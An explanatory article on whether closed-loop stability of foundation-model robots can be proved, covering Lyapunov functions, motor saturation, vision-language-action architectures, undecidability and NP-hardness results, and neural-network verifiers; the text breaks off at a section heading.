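# Closed-loop stability guarantees for foundation models: which components can be analysed and which cannot

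## Feedback loops, stability and the parts of a foundation-model robot

A foundation model is a large neural network that developers pretrain on broad data, such as text and images from the internet, and then adapt to many tasks, which now include controlling robots. The robot's cameras supply images, a person supplies an instruction, and the adapted network computes the robot's next movements. Those movements change the scene, the cameras record the change, and the network computes again. A closed-loop stability guarantee is a mathematical proof that, for every starting situation in a stated set, this cycle settles where it should and does not drift off or swing ever more wildly. Nobody has such a proof for a complete robot of this kind working among arbitrary objects. Proofs do exist for some of its components, each under its own assumptions, and engineers state them in the terms of control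 theory.

### Plant, policy and closed loop

The plant is the physical system under control. For a robot, this includes the arm, its motors and the objects it touches. The plant's state is the set of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines how it will move, such as the angle and speed of every joint and the position of a cup on the table. A policy, or controller, is the rule that turns observations into actions, whether an engineer wrote it or a network learned it. Together, the plant and policy form the closed loop. Stability is a property of this loop, so it cannot be determined from the network alone. The same network could hold one arm steady but make another with heavier links shake.

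A plant whose state is a single number is enough to show most of the ideas. Let x be the distance by which something has strayed from its target, let u be the push that the controller applies, and let the motion obey

dx/dt = 2x + u.

Without control, u is zero and the deviation grows faster as it gets larger. Starting at x = 0.1, it reaches 0.74 after one second and about 5.5 after two. The policy u = -3x opposes the deviation in proportion to its size. The closed loop is then dx/dt = 2x - 3x = -x, and a deviation of 0.1 shrinks to 0.037 after one second and keeps shrinking.

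### Stability and how to prove it

In both versions x = 0 is an equilibrium, a state where dx/dt is zero, so the system stays there. Without control it is like a pencil balanced on its point. An equilibrium is stable if, for any tolerance, the state stays within that tolerance of it forever provided it starts close enough. It is asymptotically stable if states that start nearby also converge to it. A hanging pendulum without friction is stable but not asymptotically stable, because a small swing stays small but never dies out. Friction makes it asymptotically stable.

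The equation for the one-number plant is easy to solve, but nobody can solve the equations for a robot. Aleksandr Lyapunov's method doesn't require a solution. *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024), the lecture notes for an MIT course, introduces the method with a damped pendulum. The pendulum's total energy changes at a rate of -b times the square of its angular speed, where b is the friction coefficient. The energy therefore never rises, and it can stop falling for good only when the pendulum is at rest. This proves that the pendulum must end at rest, without calculating where it would be at any particular time.

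A Lyapunov function V generalises the energy. Take a region around the equilibrium, with the equilibrium placed at x = 0. The conditions, as Tedrake gives them for a smooth function V, are these:

- V is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else in the region.
- If V never increases along the motion (dV/dt ≤ 0), the equilibrium is stable.
- If V strictly decreases everywhere except at the equilibrium (dV/dt < 0), the equilibrium is asymptotically stable.
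- If V falls at least in proportion to its own size (dV/dt ≤ -αV for some α > 0), the convergence is exponential.

Proving convergence from every possible state requires the decrease to hold everywhere and V to grow without limit as the state moves away from the equilibrium. Without the second condition, a trajectory could escape to infinity while V kept decreasing.

In the example, V = x² is a suitable Lyapunov function. By the chain rule, dV/dt = 2x · dx/dt = 2x · (-x) = -2x², which is -2V. The inequality holds at every x, so the loop converges exponentially from any starting point. Finding a suitable V proves stability, but failing to find one doesn't prove instability, because a stable system may have a Lyapunov function that nobody has tried. The proof must also establish the inequality at every point of the region. This takes a line of algebra with one variable, but a neural network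 in the loop requires a verifier, a program that proves an inequality over a whole set of inputs, finds a counterexample, or stops without an answer.

### What a limited motor does to the proof

The policy u = -3x requires a push of magnitude 30 when x is 10, but real motors have a maximum. Suppose this one can deliver at most 1 in either direction, so |u| ≤ 1. Nothing changes while |x| ≤ 1/3. Beyond that the motor saturates, and on the positive side the loop becomes dx/dt = 2x - 1. This is negative while x is below 0.5, so the state still returns to zero. At exactly 0.5 the push and the drift cancel, and above 0.5 the drift is stronger. A state that starts at 0.51 grows slowly at first, passes 1 after about two seconds and never returns.

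The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which a loop converges to its target, and here it is the interval |x| < 0.5. V = x² still proves convergence, since dV/dt = 2x(2x - 1) is negative for x between 1/3 and 0.5, and the same holds by symmetry for negative x. When x is above 0.5, 2x + u is positive for every push the motor can deliver, so x keeps growing and no controller can bring it back, even with perfect knowledge of the state. Any guarantee for this machine therefore covers only a bounded region, and a guarantee for a robot with real motors should state the region it covers.

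A forward invariant set is a set that the loop never leaves once inside. The interval |x| ≤ 0.4 is one, because V decreases at both endpoints. Tedrake states the general rule: if V does not increase anywhere in the bounded set where V is at most some level, that set is invariant, and if V strictly decreases there (except at the equilibrium), the set also lies inside the region of attraction. An invariant set need not lie entirely inside the region of attraction. With the motor limit, |x| ≤ 0.5 is forward invariant, but a start at exactly 0.5 stays there instead of converging to the equilibrium.

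Uncertainty about the plant also shrinks the region that can be certified. In the same notes, Tedrake gives the example dx/dt = -x + αx³. If α is exactly 1, the region of attraction is |x| < 1. If the engineer knows only that α lies between 3/4 and 3/2, a single Lyapunov function V that works for all those values certifies only about |x| < 0.82. The actual region may be larger, but the proof has to cover the worst value in the range.

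Then there are pushes that no controller ordered, such as a bump from a passer-by or an error in a sensor. Write them as d, never larger than D in size, and the loop without a motor limit becomes dx/dt = -x + d. Its deviation obeys

|x(t)| ≤ |x(0)| e^(-t) + D.

The effect of the initial state fades, and the remaining deviation is no larger than the disturbance. This property is called input-to-state stability, which means that bounded disturbances cause only bounded deviations, with a known relation between the two. It doesn't guarantee exact convergence, but that is often acceptable. Tedrake gives the example of a quadrotor drone that may settle at a pitch of 0.01 radians, as long as it definitely does not flip over. Engineers can also combine guarantees for different components by treating the error of one as the disturbance d in the analysis of the next.

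The motor limit also breaks this once the disturbance is large enough. With D = 0.1, the range of starting points guaranteed to return shrinks from |x| < 0.5 to |x| < 0.45. A constant push of 0.4 drives the state away even when it starts at the target, because the policy's correction is too weak near zero, and by the time the motor reaches full strength, the drift and the push together exceed it.

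### Stability, safety and getting the job done

Stability and safety are separate properties. Here, safety means that the state never enters a forbidden set. Suppose the stretch from x = 0.2 to 0.3 is a hot surface. The loop dx/dt = -x is stable, but if it starts at 0.4, it passes through the hot surface on its way to the target. A vehicle that circles an empty car park forever is safe but never settles anywhere. Safety can be proved with a barrier function, which Tedrake presents as a close relative of the Lyapunov function. The barrier function is positive on the forbidden states, negative at the start, and never increases along the motion, so the loop cannot reach a forbidden state from the start.

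Task success is distinct from both stability and safety. An arm that locks itself in its rest posture is stable, and safe in most rooms, but it does no useful work. The target in a stability proof is a point in a mathematical space, and the proof does not show whether reaching that point means a shirt has been folded. Household tasks also seldom have a single resting state. While a robot loads a dishwasher, its target keeps moving, and a stability claim usually concerns how closely the arm follows it.

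Success in tests does not imply stability beyond the tested conditions. With the same plant and policy, the limited loop succeeds in every test that starts within |x| < 0.4 and fails in every test that starts at x = 0.51.

### From camera to motor

Most foundation models that now control robots are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which map camera images and an instruction to robot actions. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the term was introduced with RT-2, which expressed robot actions as text tokens, the units of text that a language model processes and generates. Later VLAs have more varied outputs, but most are still built by taking a pretrained vision-language model, which already relates images to words, and training it further on recordings of robots.

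One current example is π0.7, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The paper on it, *π0.7* (2026), describes the system in enough detail for an outsider to trace the signal through all of it. The model receives images from up to four cameras, each of which can also supply up to six earlier frames taken a second apart. It also receives the joint positions and a written instruction. A person or a second model can add the next subtask in words ("open the fridge door"), and an image generator with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) can add a picture of how the scene should soon look.

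These inputs go into the pretrained backbone, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters that turns images and text into internal features. A smaller network with 860 million parameters, the action generator, takes those features as input. It starts from random numbers and refines them into a movement in five steps, so the same images can produce different movements.

The model outputs an action chunk, a sequence of 50 actions predicted at once. The robot executes 15 or 25 of them before it switches to a new chunk. Most of the robots in the paper execute 50 actions a second, so they switch every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. The UR5e, a heavier industrial arm, executes 20 a second, so it switches every 0.75 or 1.25 seconds. Computing a chunk takes between 38 and 127 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor, depending on how many of the optional inputs are used. The robot is therefore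 acting on increasingly out-of-date images as it works through a chunk, and delay alone can destabilise an otherwise stable loop.

The low-level controller sits below the network and makes the motors follow the network's commands. π0.7 uses a simple proportional-derivative (PD) controller, which pushes each joint toward the commanded position in proportion to its distance from that position and damps the motion in proportion to speed. The running example's u = -3x works the same way but without damping. The controller acts on the plant, which consists of the motors, the gripper and whatever the gripper is holding.

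Action chunks are standard across the field. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) puts their usual length at 10 to 50 actions and notes that π0, an ancestor of π0.7, runs about twice a second. Slow and fast processing are separated partly because a robot has to respond to a scene at two different rates. *Leap-VLA* (2026) estimates that the meaning of a scene, including which objects are present and what the task requires, changes about once a second, while reactions to contact and slippage need 20 to 50 updates a second. A network of several billion parameters is poorly suited to running at the faster rate.

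Other developers divide the work at different points. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025) describes a model for humanoid robots with 2.2 billion parameters, 1.34 billion of them in the backbone. The backbone runs 10 times a second, and the action part outputs 120 motor actions a second. Each chunk of 16 actions takes 0.064 seconds to compute and lasts 0.13 seconds. This design leaves far less time between observations than π0.7's.

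The humanoid in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* has three layers. The slowest interprets scenes and language, a middle network sets targets for all joints 200 times a second, and the lowest, a network of 10 million parameters, sends commands to the motors 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot upright. Figure reports that this lowest network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. A PD controller is a one-line formula that textbook methods can analyse. Helix 02 has a learned network in that position, so anyone seeking a proof must analyse a neural network even at the lowest layer, though one about 400 times smaller than π0.7's backbone.

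### Proved, bounded or observed

People say "the robot is stable" on very different grounds, and the limited loop with |u| ≤ 1 can illustrate each of them.

The strongest claim is a proof that the loop converges to zero from every state in a set, such as every x with |x| < 0.5. This guarantee is deterministic, but it depends entirely on the model of the plant. If the true drift is 2.5x instead of the modelled 2x, the loop converges only from |x| < 0.4.

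A weaker claim bounds the chance of failure. Suppose a tester draws 300 starting states independently from a stated distribution and the loop converges from all of them. Then, with 95 percent confidence, a new start from the same distribution has less than a 1 percent chance of failing. This test requires no model of the plant, which helps when the plant includes something hard to model, such as a crumpled shirt. But the bound does not identify which states fail. If the starts are drawn uniformly from |x| < 0.502, about 0.4 percent of them lie outside the region of attraction, and the loop fails every time it starts from one of these states, such as 0.501. A run of 300 has about a 30 percent chance of missing all of them, and the 1 percent bound would still be correct.

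Test reports are the weakest evidence of stability, and by far the most common for foundation-model robots. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the company's own account of the model, describes a robot that was simply told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. It did part of the task after a few false starts but did not finish. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The network and the appliance were the same and only the words had changed, so success in a test depends on the testers' instructions as well as the objects on the counter.

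An impressive film from Figure shows Helix 02 unloading and reloading a dishwasher for four minutes, 61 actions in a row, without human help. The Decoder's *figure ai shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that the company gave no error rate or number of attempts, and that nobody outside the company knows how the robot would cope with a different kitchen. If Figure had counted its attempts and failures, with kitchens and starting positions drawn from a stated distribution, it could have made a claim of the middle kind about the same robot.

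## Why the whole loop is hard to prove stable

A line of algebra was enough to analyse the one-number plant because its target, equation of motion and policy were all known. A robot that runs on a foundation model has no agreed target, its equations of motion are only partly known, and its policy is a network with billions of parameters. Better definitions and faster computers would each remove some of the difficulty, but part of it follows from a theorem and will remain.

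### A task names no equilibrium

A Lyapunov function is zero at the target, so a proof needs a target. The instruction "tidy the table" doesn't define one, because many arrangements of plates count as tidy, two people may disagree about which, and nothing in the instruction requires the arm to come to rest. An engineer first has to replace the instruction with a mathematical statement, usually tracking, reaching a goal while avoiding something, or bounded deviation. The one-number plant without its motor limit can show what a proof of each requires.

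Tracking means following a reference r that moves. With the policy u = -3x + r, the loop becomes dx/dt = -x + r. If r never changes faster than R per second, the tracking error obeys

|x(t) - r(t)| ≤ |x(0) - r(0)| e^(-t) + R.

This bound has the same form as the earlier one for disturbances, with the speed of the reference in place of the disturbance. Using it requires the reference r, which for a robot means a path for every joint.

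A reach-avoid target might be to come within 0.05 of zero in two seconds without touching the hot surface between 0.2 and 0.3. From x = 0.15, the policy u = -3x does this in 1.1 seconds. From 0.4, no policy can do it, because x would have to cross the surface. A designer who writes the target down can see this before building the controller. Bounded deviation is a weaker target, which requires only that x stay within 0.1 of zero forever. It does if it starts in that range and no disturbance exceeds 0.1, because at x = 0.1 the loop pulls it back at a rate of 0.1.

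For the table, each of these needs a decision that neither control theory nor a verifier can make, such as which positions of which objects count as tidy. *LLM-Guided Synthesis, Testing, and Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zheng, Baruah and Thompson, 2026), a report on an expert meeting in Japan, lists the construction of formal specifications among the field's open problems. At the meeting, Ruzica Piskac of Yale pointed out that legal, policy or ethical considerations often make it hard to formalise the desired properties in advance. Xi Zheng showed language models extracting specifications from traffic rules and accident reports. That looks promising for cars, but kitchens have no written rulebook. A person would also still have to check that the extracted specification matches what people want.

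### Missing equations

A proof that V decreases requires the equation for dx/dt. Mechanics provides it for an arm moving in free air. Once a finger touches a cup, the contact force jumps from zero, and whether the cup slips depends on a friction coefficient that a little grease can change. There is no agreed short list of numbers to describe the state of a crumpled shirt. People are even harder to model. An engineer can treat a bump from a person as a disturbance d of size at most D, but people react to what the robot does, so the bound D is an assumption about human behaviour as well as about force.

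The controller also receives images rather than the state, so the loop includes a function from the positions of things to pixels, which nobody has written down for a real kitchen. Zheng and colleagues give the lack of suitable modelling abstractions as one reason strong guarantees are difficult for such systems. A simulator contains equations for all of this, but a proof that used them would apply to the simulator, and someone would still have to bound the difference between the simulator and the kitchen. Engineers can, with effort, measure friction and allow for a range of values, but they have no mathematical definition of the shirt or the person to start from.

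### Undecidable even with every equation known

Even if someone filled both gaps and wrote down the target, the plant and the network exactly, there might still be no general way to determine whether the loop is stable. Stability is undecidable for quite simple classes of loop, which means that no program can stop with the right answer for every loop in the class. The standard example of an undecidable question is the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will ever stop.

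The central result for stability dates from 2001 and comes from Blondel, Bournez and colleagues, in *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable*. Their systems move in steps. At each step the state, a list of n numbers, is multiplied by a fixed matrix A, and any entry above 1 or below -1 is then cut back to that limit:

x(t+1) = sat(A x(t)).

The clipping has the same shape as the motor limit in the running example. The whole formula is also a single-layer recurrent neural network.

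When the state is a single number, the loop x(t+1) = sat(ax(t)) is stable exactly when a lies strictly between -1 and 1. With two numbers, clipping can hold the state away from zero even when small deviations die out. Take the matrix with rows (2, -1) and (3, -1.5). Near zero nothing is clipped, so stability there depends only on the matrix's eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks vectors along certain directions. These are 0 and 0.5, so small deviations die out. For example, (0.1, 0.1) goes to (0.1, 0.15), which then halves at every step. But the matrix sends (1, 1) to (1, 1.5), and clipping turns that back into (1, 1), so a loop that starts there never moves.

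A computer can find a trap like this one. But Blondel and colleagues proved that some of these systems are not stable even though they have no trap or repeating cycle away from zero, so searching for traps and cycles cannot detect every failure.

The proof constructs the matrix A so that repeatedly updating the state simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The digits of the state encode the contents of the machine's tape. Stability concerns every starting state, including those that encode a nonsensical tape, whereas the ordinary halting problem concerns a single starting point. The proof therefore uses Hooper's 1966 result that no program can determine whether a Turing machine halts from every possible configuration. One extra coordinate stays at full value only while the simulated computation keeps running; otherwise it falls to zero, and so does the rest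 of the state. The system thus converges from every start exactly when the machine halts from every configuration, so a program that could decide stability could also decide this halting problem, which is impossible.

Although stability is undecidable in general, a program can confirm it for any system that is stable. If the eigenvalue test succeeds, the program computes where the whole cube of possible states ends up after each successive step. It stops once the result lies strictly inside the cube, because no clipping happens after that. This search eventually stops for every stable system, but it never stops for the two-number matrix above, because the state (1, 1) always remains in the result. There is no general way to know whether a search that is still running will stop.

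The step from here to neural controllers is short. A ReLU, the most common simple unit in neural networks, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Korda (2021), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, observed that two of them reproduce the clipping exactly:

sat(x) = ReLU(x + 1) - ReLU(x - 1) - 1.

Stability is undecidable for linear plants with ReLU controllers, even when the controller has only one hidden layer. The proof uses a plant that only stores the network's last output.

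A similar result holds for safety, meaning that the loop never reaches a given set of bad states. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) proved that this is undecidable, even from a single starting state and with a plant that only passes the network's output back. They built ReLU networks with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers in which each pass executes one instruction of a two-counter machine, a very simple computer that is as powerful as any other. The inputs hold the line number and the two counters. The loop reaches the bad set exactly when the machine stops, and no algorithm can decide whether every such machine stops.

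For some plants, including those that switch among several linear rules, Schilling and Zimmermann also found a search that will eventually detect a bad state if one is reachable. If the loop is safe, however, the search may run forever, so the engineer may never get confirmation of safety. For saturated linear systems, by contrast, a procedure is sure to confirm stability eventually if the system is stable.

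The same difficulty arises without neural networks. Model predictive control (MPC), a standard industrial method, recomputes the best next inputs at every step by solving a small optimisation problem. *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (Löfberg, 2026) proves that stability is undecidable for MPC even when the controller looks only one step ahead. In continuous time, *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (Korda, 2026) settles a question V. I. Arnold posed in 1976 by proving that no algorithm can decide, for all equations dx/dt = F(x) with F a polynomial, whether the equilibrium is stable. *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (Shevchenko, Liu and Liu, 2026) proves the corresponding result for convergence from every starting state. Both polynomial papers are only weeks old, but Korda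 and the Shevchenko team have each formalised their main theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

The constructions store unlimited information in the state, as endless digits or as counters that grow forever, which a digital controller can't do. A loop with finitely many states is decidable, because a program can follow every state until it repeats. But seven joint angles and seven joint speeds, at 16 bits each, already give about 10^67 combinations, which is too many to check, and the plant isn't digital. Limiting the range of the state does not by itself make the problem decidable, since Löfberg showed that the MPC problem remains undecidable when every state lies between -1 and 1.

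### The cost of one pass through a network

A less ambitious question is whether any input in one set can produce an output in another after a single pass through the network, where both sets are described by linear inequalities. Much of closed-loop verification reduces to this question. To check a proposed Lyapunov function V, the verifier looks for a state in the region, away from the target, at which V fails to decrease in the next step. If the plant, the network and V are all piecewise linear, this is a question about one pass through a somewhat larger network.

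This question is decidable. Each ReLU is either on or off, and once that pattern is fixed, the network is a linear function and a computer can solve the remaining problem quickly. But 300 units can have as many as 2^300 patterns, or about 10^90. Good verifiers rule out most patterns without checking each one, but exponential running time in the worst case appears unavoidable because the problem is NP-complete. A proposed solution to such a problem is quick to check, but every known method of finding one takes exponentially long on some instances. In verification, the solution is a counterexample, so it is easy to confirm that a given input is bad but laborious to show that no bad input exists.

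Katz and colleagues claimed NP-completeness in 2017 and are still usually cited for it. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) found that their proof was flawed, although the claim was correct. To show that solutions are easy to check, Katz and colleagues guessed an input and ran the network on it, but they set no limit on how many digits the guessed numbers might need. To show hardness, they encoded a logical puzzle, with numbers near 0 and 1 standing for false and true, but the encoding allowed some in-between numbers that solved the network problem without solving the puzzle. They repaired the encoding in a later version but left the gap about digits. Sälzer and Lange closed that gap by guessing the on-off pattern instead of the input.

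They also showed that the problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values: one negative, zero and one positive. But if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

That last result doesn't extend to the whole loop. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025) notes that deciding asymptotic stability is NP-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, even when the network is a single neuron. With only one neuron, the difficulty comes from the plant.

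NP-completeness means that no verification method can be fast on every network unless P = NP, though some could still be fast on many. In practice, the obstacle is computing time. The numerical examples in Korda's 2021 paper use networks of several hundred neurons, while π0.7's action generator alone has 860 million parameters. Large models also contain operations that are not piecewise linear, which a verifier has to approximate before it can start.

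### Memory, chance and retraining

The analysis so far has treated the policy as a fixed function of the present state. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) sets out what a proof must cover without that assumption. Its state includes the plant's state, the controller's memory and adjustable parameters, which controller is active, how the components are connected, and the current goal. A Lyapunov function must account for all of these. For π0.7, the memory alone can include 24 earlier camera images.

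Standard theory covers each kind of change in isolation, provided that parameters drift slowly and switches between controllers are rare enough. According to Eslami and Yu, the difficulty is that these changes interact. Switching too fast can destabilise a system even without parameter drift. For example, suppose a state consists of two numbers and is updated by one of two rules. Rule P replaces the first number with twice the second and sets the second to zero. Rule Q replaces the second with twice the first and sets the first to zero. Applying either rule twice in a row brings any state to zero, but alternating them from (1, 0), beginning with Q, gives (0, 2), then (4, 0), then (0, 8). When a second model picks the robot's next subtask, its choices can cause this kind of switching, so a separate proof for each subtask isn't enough.

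Random sampling can rule out a proof of convergence for all time. Suppose a policy for the limited plant, |u| ≤ 1, adds a normally distributed random number to its command ten times a second, before the motor limit applies. A normal distribution has no largest value, so every run of four draws has some chance of holding the motor at full push away from zero. From anywhere in |x| < 0.5, about 0.35 seconds of full push is enough to carry the state past 0.5, and the motor can't bring it back. This will happen if the loop runs long enough, although with small random numbers the wait may exceed the age of the universe. An engineer can still try to bound the probability of failure per hour. If the random part has a small enough fixed limit, the analysis can treat it as an ordinary disturbance.

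Fine-tuning, or training an existing network further on new data, replaces the policy that the proof was about. If an update weakened u = -3x to u = -1.9x, the loop without a motor limit would become dx/dt = 0.1x, and deviations would grow. An engineer can prepare for updates by proving stability for a range of policies. Here V = x² decreases for every gain above 2, so one proof covers all updates that keep the gain above 2. Nobody knows a comparably simple condition for a large network, so each new version needs a new proof. Memory and retraining mainly add work, and sampling weakens the conclusion, but none of them shows that a proof is impossible.

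Stability has no settled definition when a language model acts through software instead of motors. An agent that repairs a program changes files, test results and its own stored text. There is no agreed measure of how far a half-repaired program is from a working one, and without such a measure "converges" has no meaning. Recent papers fill the gap with assumptions. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) treats the model's error as an outside disturbance and its calls as irregularly timed samples, which gives a bound on the deviation only if the error can be bounded. Another survey, *When control meets large language models* (2026), covers work that treats the language model as a system with a state and analyses the stability of its internal representations. Eslami and Yu assume a physical plant with known equations and set the ambiguity of language to zero. Paul (2026), in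 *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable*, redefines stability as an average reward that does not fall. In his test of 60 episodes per run, reward drifted slightly downward in three runs out of four, which he attributes to having too few episodes for 729 possible configurations. He also describes an anonymous 2026 paper that comes closer to the classical sense of stability, with a Lyapunov function verified in Lean. That paper concerns a cyber-defence agent that picks its next tool from a finite catalogue of deterministic ones, and few software agents are that constrained.

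### What the theorems leave open

Undecidability does not rule out proving a particular neural-network loop stable. The theorems rule out a single program that answers correctly for every loop in a class, so any general method must sometimes return "don't know" or run forever. The limited loop of the running example belongs to a difficult class, linear plants with clipped inputs, but its proof took two lines. Löfberg makes the same point about MPC, noting that his result does not prevent engineers from designing stable controllers or verifying particular ones. Some subclasses are easy throughout. Blondel and colleagues showed that if the matrix A in a saturated linear system is symmetric, the eigenvalue test settles global stability as well. The theorems do not prevent designers from choosing a controller because its proof is easy.

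Nor is there a shortage of Lyapunov functions. The converse Lyapunov theorems guarantee that if an equilibrium is asymptotically stable, and the equations are reasonably well behaved, a smooth Lyapunov function exists. One way to construct it is to add up the squared deviation over the whole future:

V(x₀) = ∫₀^∞ x(t)² dt, where x(0) = x₀.

For the loop dx/dt = -x, this gives V = x₀²/2, which is half the function used earlier. With the motor limit, the integral grows without bound as x₀ approaches 0.5, because the state stays near 0.5 for longer before returning, so the integral also marks the edge of the region of attraction. However, the recipe requires every future trajectory, and those would already show whether the loop was stable. The theorem guarantees that a stable loop has a Lyapunov function but gives little help in finding it.

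A practical search has to choose the possible forms of V in advance and may leave out the right one. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field* (2026) presents a stable polynomial system with only two state variables that has no polynomial Lyapunov function, although polynomials are a natural choice for V. For that family, a slightly richer form, built from a polynomial and a few explicit inequalities, always works. Shevchenko and colleagues use this fact to describe a search that tries one degree after another and stops exactly when the system is stable. No program can calculate in advance how high the degree must go. If one could, the search could stop at that degree and correctly answer "unstable", which would make an undecidable problem decidable.

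Neural controllers also have a converse theorem, but with stricter conditions. Korda showed in the 2021 paper that a polynomial Lyapunov function exists on any bounded region under two conditions: the network has a finite Lipschitz constant (the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input), and the loop already has a twice-differentiable Lyapunov function that satisfies certain quadratic bounds. Exponential convergence comes close to ensuring the second condition, but he could not prove that it is sufficient. He searches for the polynomial using semidefinite programming, a type of optimisation that computers handle well at moderate size. If the search fails at one degree, the engineer can raise the degree, which takes more computation, or change the controller.

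## Complete proofs for small neural controllers

Designers can still choose a controller that is easy to prove stable despite the undecidability theorems, and researchers have done this with neural controllers for pendulums, carts and simplified drones. They train one small network as the controller and another as the Lyapunov function V, then use a verifier to check the Lyapunov conditions at every state in a region. Every system below whose convergence they proved has a state of two to six numbers.

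### What the verifier checks

A trained network almost never equals exactly zero at the target, so it fails the textbook definition of a Lyapunov function there. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, use a condition that leaves out a small zone around the target. Take a box of states and two levels of V, with c₁ below c₂. The verifier has to establish two facts:

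- dV/dt is negative at every state in the box where V lies between c₁ and c₂.
- Wherever V is at most c₂ on the surface of the box, the motion points inward.

Every trajectory that starts in the box with V ≤ c₂ therefore reaches the smaller set V ≤ c₁ in finite time and stays there. It cannot leave the region where it started, because V would have to rise above c₂ while it was decreasing, or the trajectory would have to cross the surface of the box against the direction of motion.

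The second check is necessary because the verifier examines V only inside the box. A trajectory could leave the box while V was still falling, and the proof would not cover it after that. For a pendulum, the box limits the angle and the speed. On the face with the largest angle, any positive speed takes the pendulum out of the box, so V has to exceed c₂ on that part of the face.

For the running example with |u| ≤ 1, take V = x², the box |x| ≤ 0.45, c₁ = 0.01 and c₂ = 0.2025. The states to check have |x| between 0.1 and 0.45. Since dV/dt = 2x · dx/dt, showing that dx/dt is negative from x = 0.1 to x = 0.45 is enough for the positive side. This range includes the surface of the box at 0.45, and the negative side follows by symmetry.

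### A proof by hand in five pieces

For positive x, the clipped policy u = -3x equals ReLU(1 - 3x) - 1, which is a network with one unit. Suppose x lies somewhere between l and h. The drift 2x is then at most 2h. The motor pushes back least at the lower end, where u is -3l, or -1 if the motor is already saturated. Therefore

dx/dt ≤ 2h - min(3l, 1).

On the whole range this gives 0.9 - 0.3 = 0.6, which proves nothing. The bound combines the drift at x = 0.45 with the push at x = 0.1, and no single state has both. Cutting the range into pieces reduces the mismatch:

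| Range of x | Largest drift | Weakest push | Upper bound on dx/dt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.14 | 0.28 | -0.30 | -0.02 |
| 0.14 to 0.20 | 0.40 | -0.42 | -0.02 |
| 0.20 to 0.29 | 0.58 | -0.60 | -0.02 |
| 0.29 to 0.42 | 0.84 | -0.87 | -0.03 |
| 0.42 to 0.45 | 0.90 | -1.00 | -0.10 |

All five bounds are negative, so every trajectory that starts within |x| ≤ 0.45 reaches |x| ≤ 0.1 and stays there.

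The same arithmetic works for a network of any size. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) gives the rule for a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds b. If the inputs lie within a radius r of a centre γ, the outputs lie within |W|r of Wγ + b, where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. Here x has centre 0.275 and radius 0.175, so 1 - 3x has centre 0.175 and radius 0.525 and lies between -0.35 and 0.7. A ReLU then acts on the two ends of each interval separately.

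A program finds the cuts by branch-and-bound. It computes a bound for the whole range and stops if the bound is negative. Otherwise, it cuts the range in half and repeats the process on each half. On this example, halving also produces five pieces and requires computing nine bounds. If the program finds a state where dx/dt is actually positive, it returns that state as a counterexample.

### Straight lines in place of intervals

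Interval bounds are loose because they treat the x in the drift and the x in the policy as two unrelated numbers. Linear bounds keep the connection. Between z = -0.35 and z = 0.7, the graph of ReLU(z) lies on or below the straight line joining its end points, which is (2/3)(z + 0.35). Substituting z = 1 - 3x gives ReLU(1 - 3x) ≤ 0.9 - 2x, so u ≤ -0.1 - 2x, and

dx/dt ≤ 2x - 0.1 - 2x = -0.1.

The two terms in x cancel, and one piece covers the whole range. The bound also limits the time: a state that starts at 0.45 falls by at least 0.1 per second, so it reaches 0.1 within 3.5 seconds. (The true time is about 1.8.)

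The verifier α,β-CROWN automates this. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for control engineers, describes its method. The user writes the plant, the controller and V as one computation graph, a network of elementary operations such as additions, multiplications and ReLUs. The verifier bounds each operation between two linear functions and combines these bounds into a single linear bound on the final expression. The worst value of a linear function over a box is at a corner, and the signs of the coefficients determine which one. If the bound is inconclusive, the verifier splits the box and repeats the calculation on each part. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of these boxes at once. Engineers can verify safety with a barrier function the same way by changing a few lines of code.

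An older solver, dReal, is closer to the five-piece calculation. It handles general formulas, including sines and exponentials, by computing intervals and splitting boxes in two. When a box is narrower than a set tolerance, dReal stops splitting it and reports it as a possible violation. That report may be a false alarm, but a report that no violation exists is a proof.

### Why dimension matters so much

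When the state is one number, a grid with five pieces per dimension has only five boxes, which a computer can check easily. A drone's state usually has 12 dimensions, covering position, orientation, and linear and angular velocity, and the same grid then has 5¹², or about 244 million, boxes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. If a verifier split the range of each input in two, the number of boxes would have more than 45,000 digits.

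Real verifiers avoid most of that grid by subdividing a region only where a bound fails, and the example shows how much computation a better bound can avoid. But worst-case computation still grows exponentially, as the NP-completeness result suggests, and linear bounds get looser as more operations are chained together. Multiplication is particularly difficult. In continuous time, dV/dt is the gradient of V multiplied by the velocity of the state, and linear bounds on a product of two varying quantities are loose. Li and colleagues identify this as the main obstacle to higher dimensions. They derived tighter linear bounds for the derivatives of tanh and sigmoid, which help, but the products are still hard to bound.

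### The zone around the target

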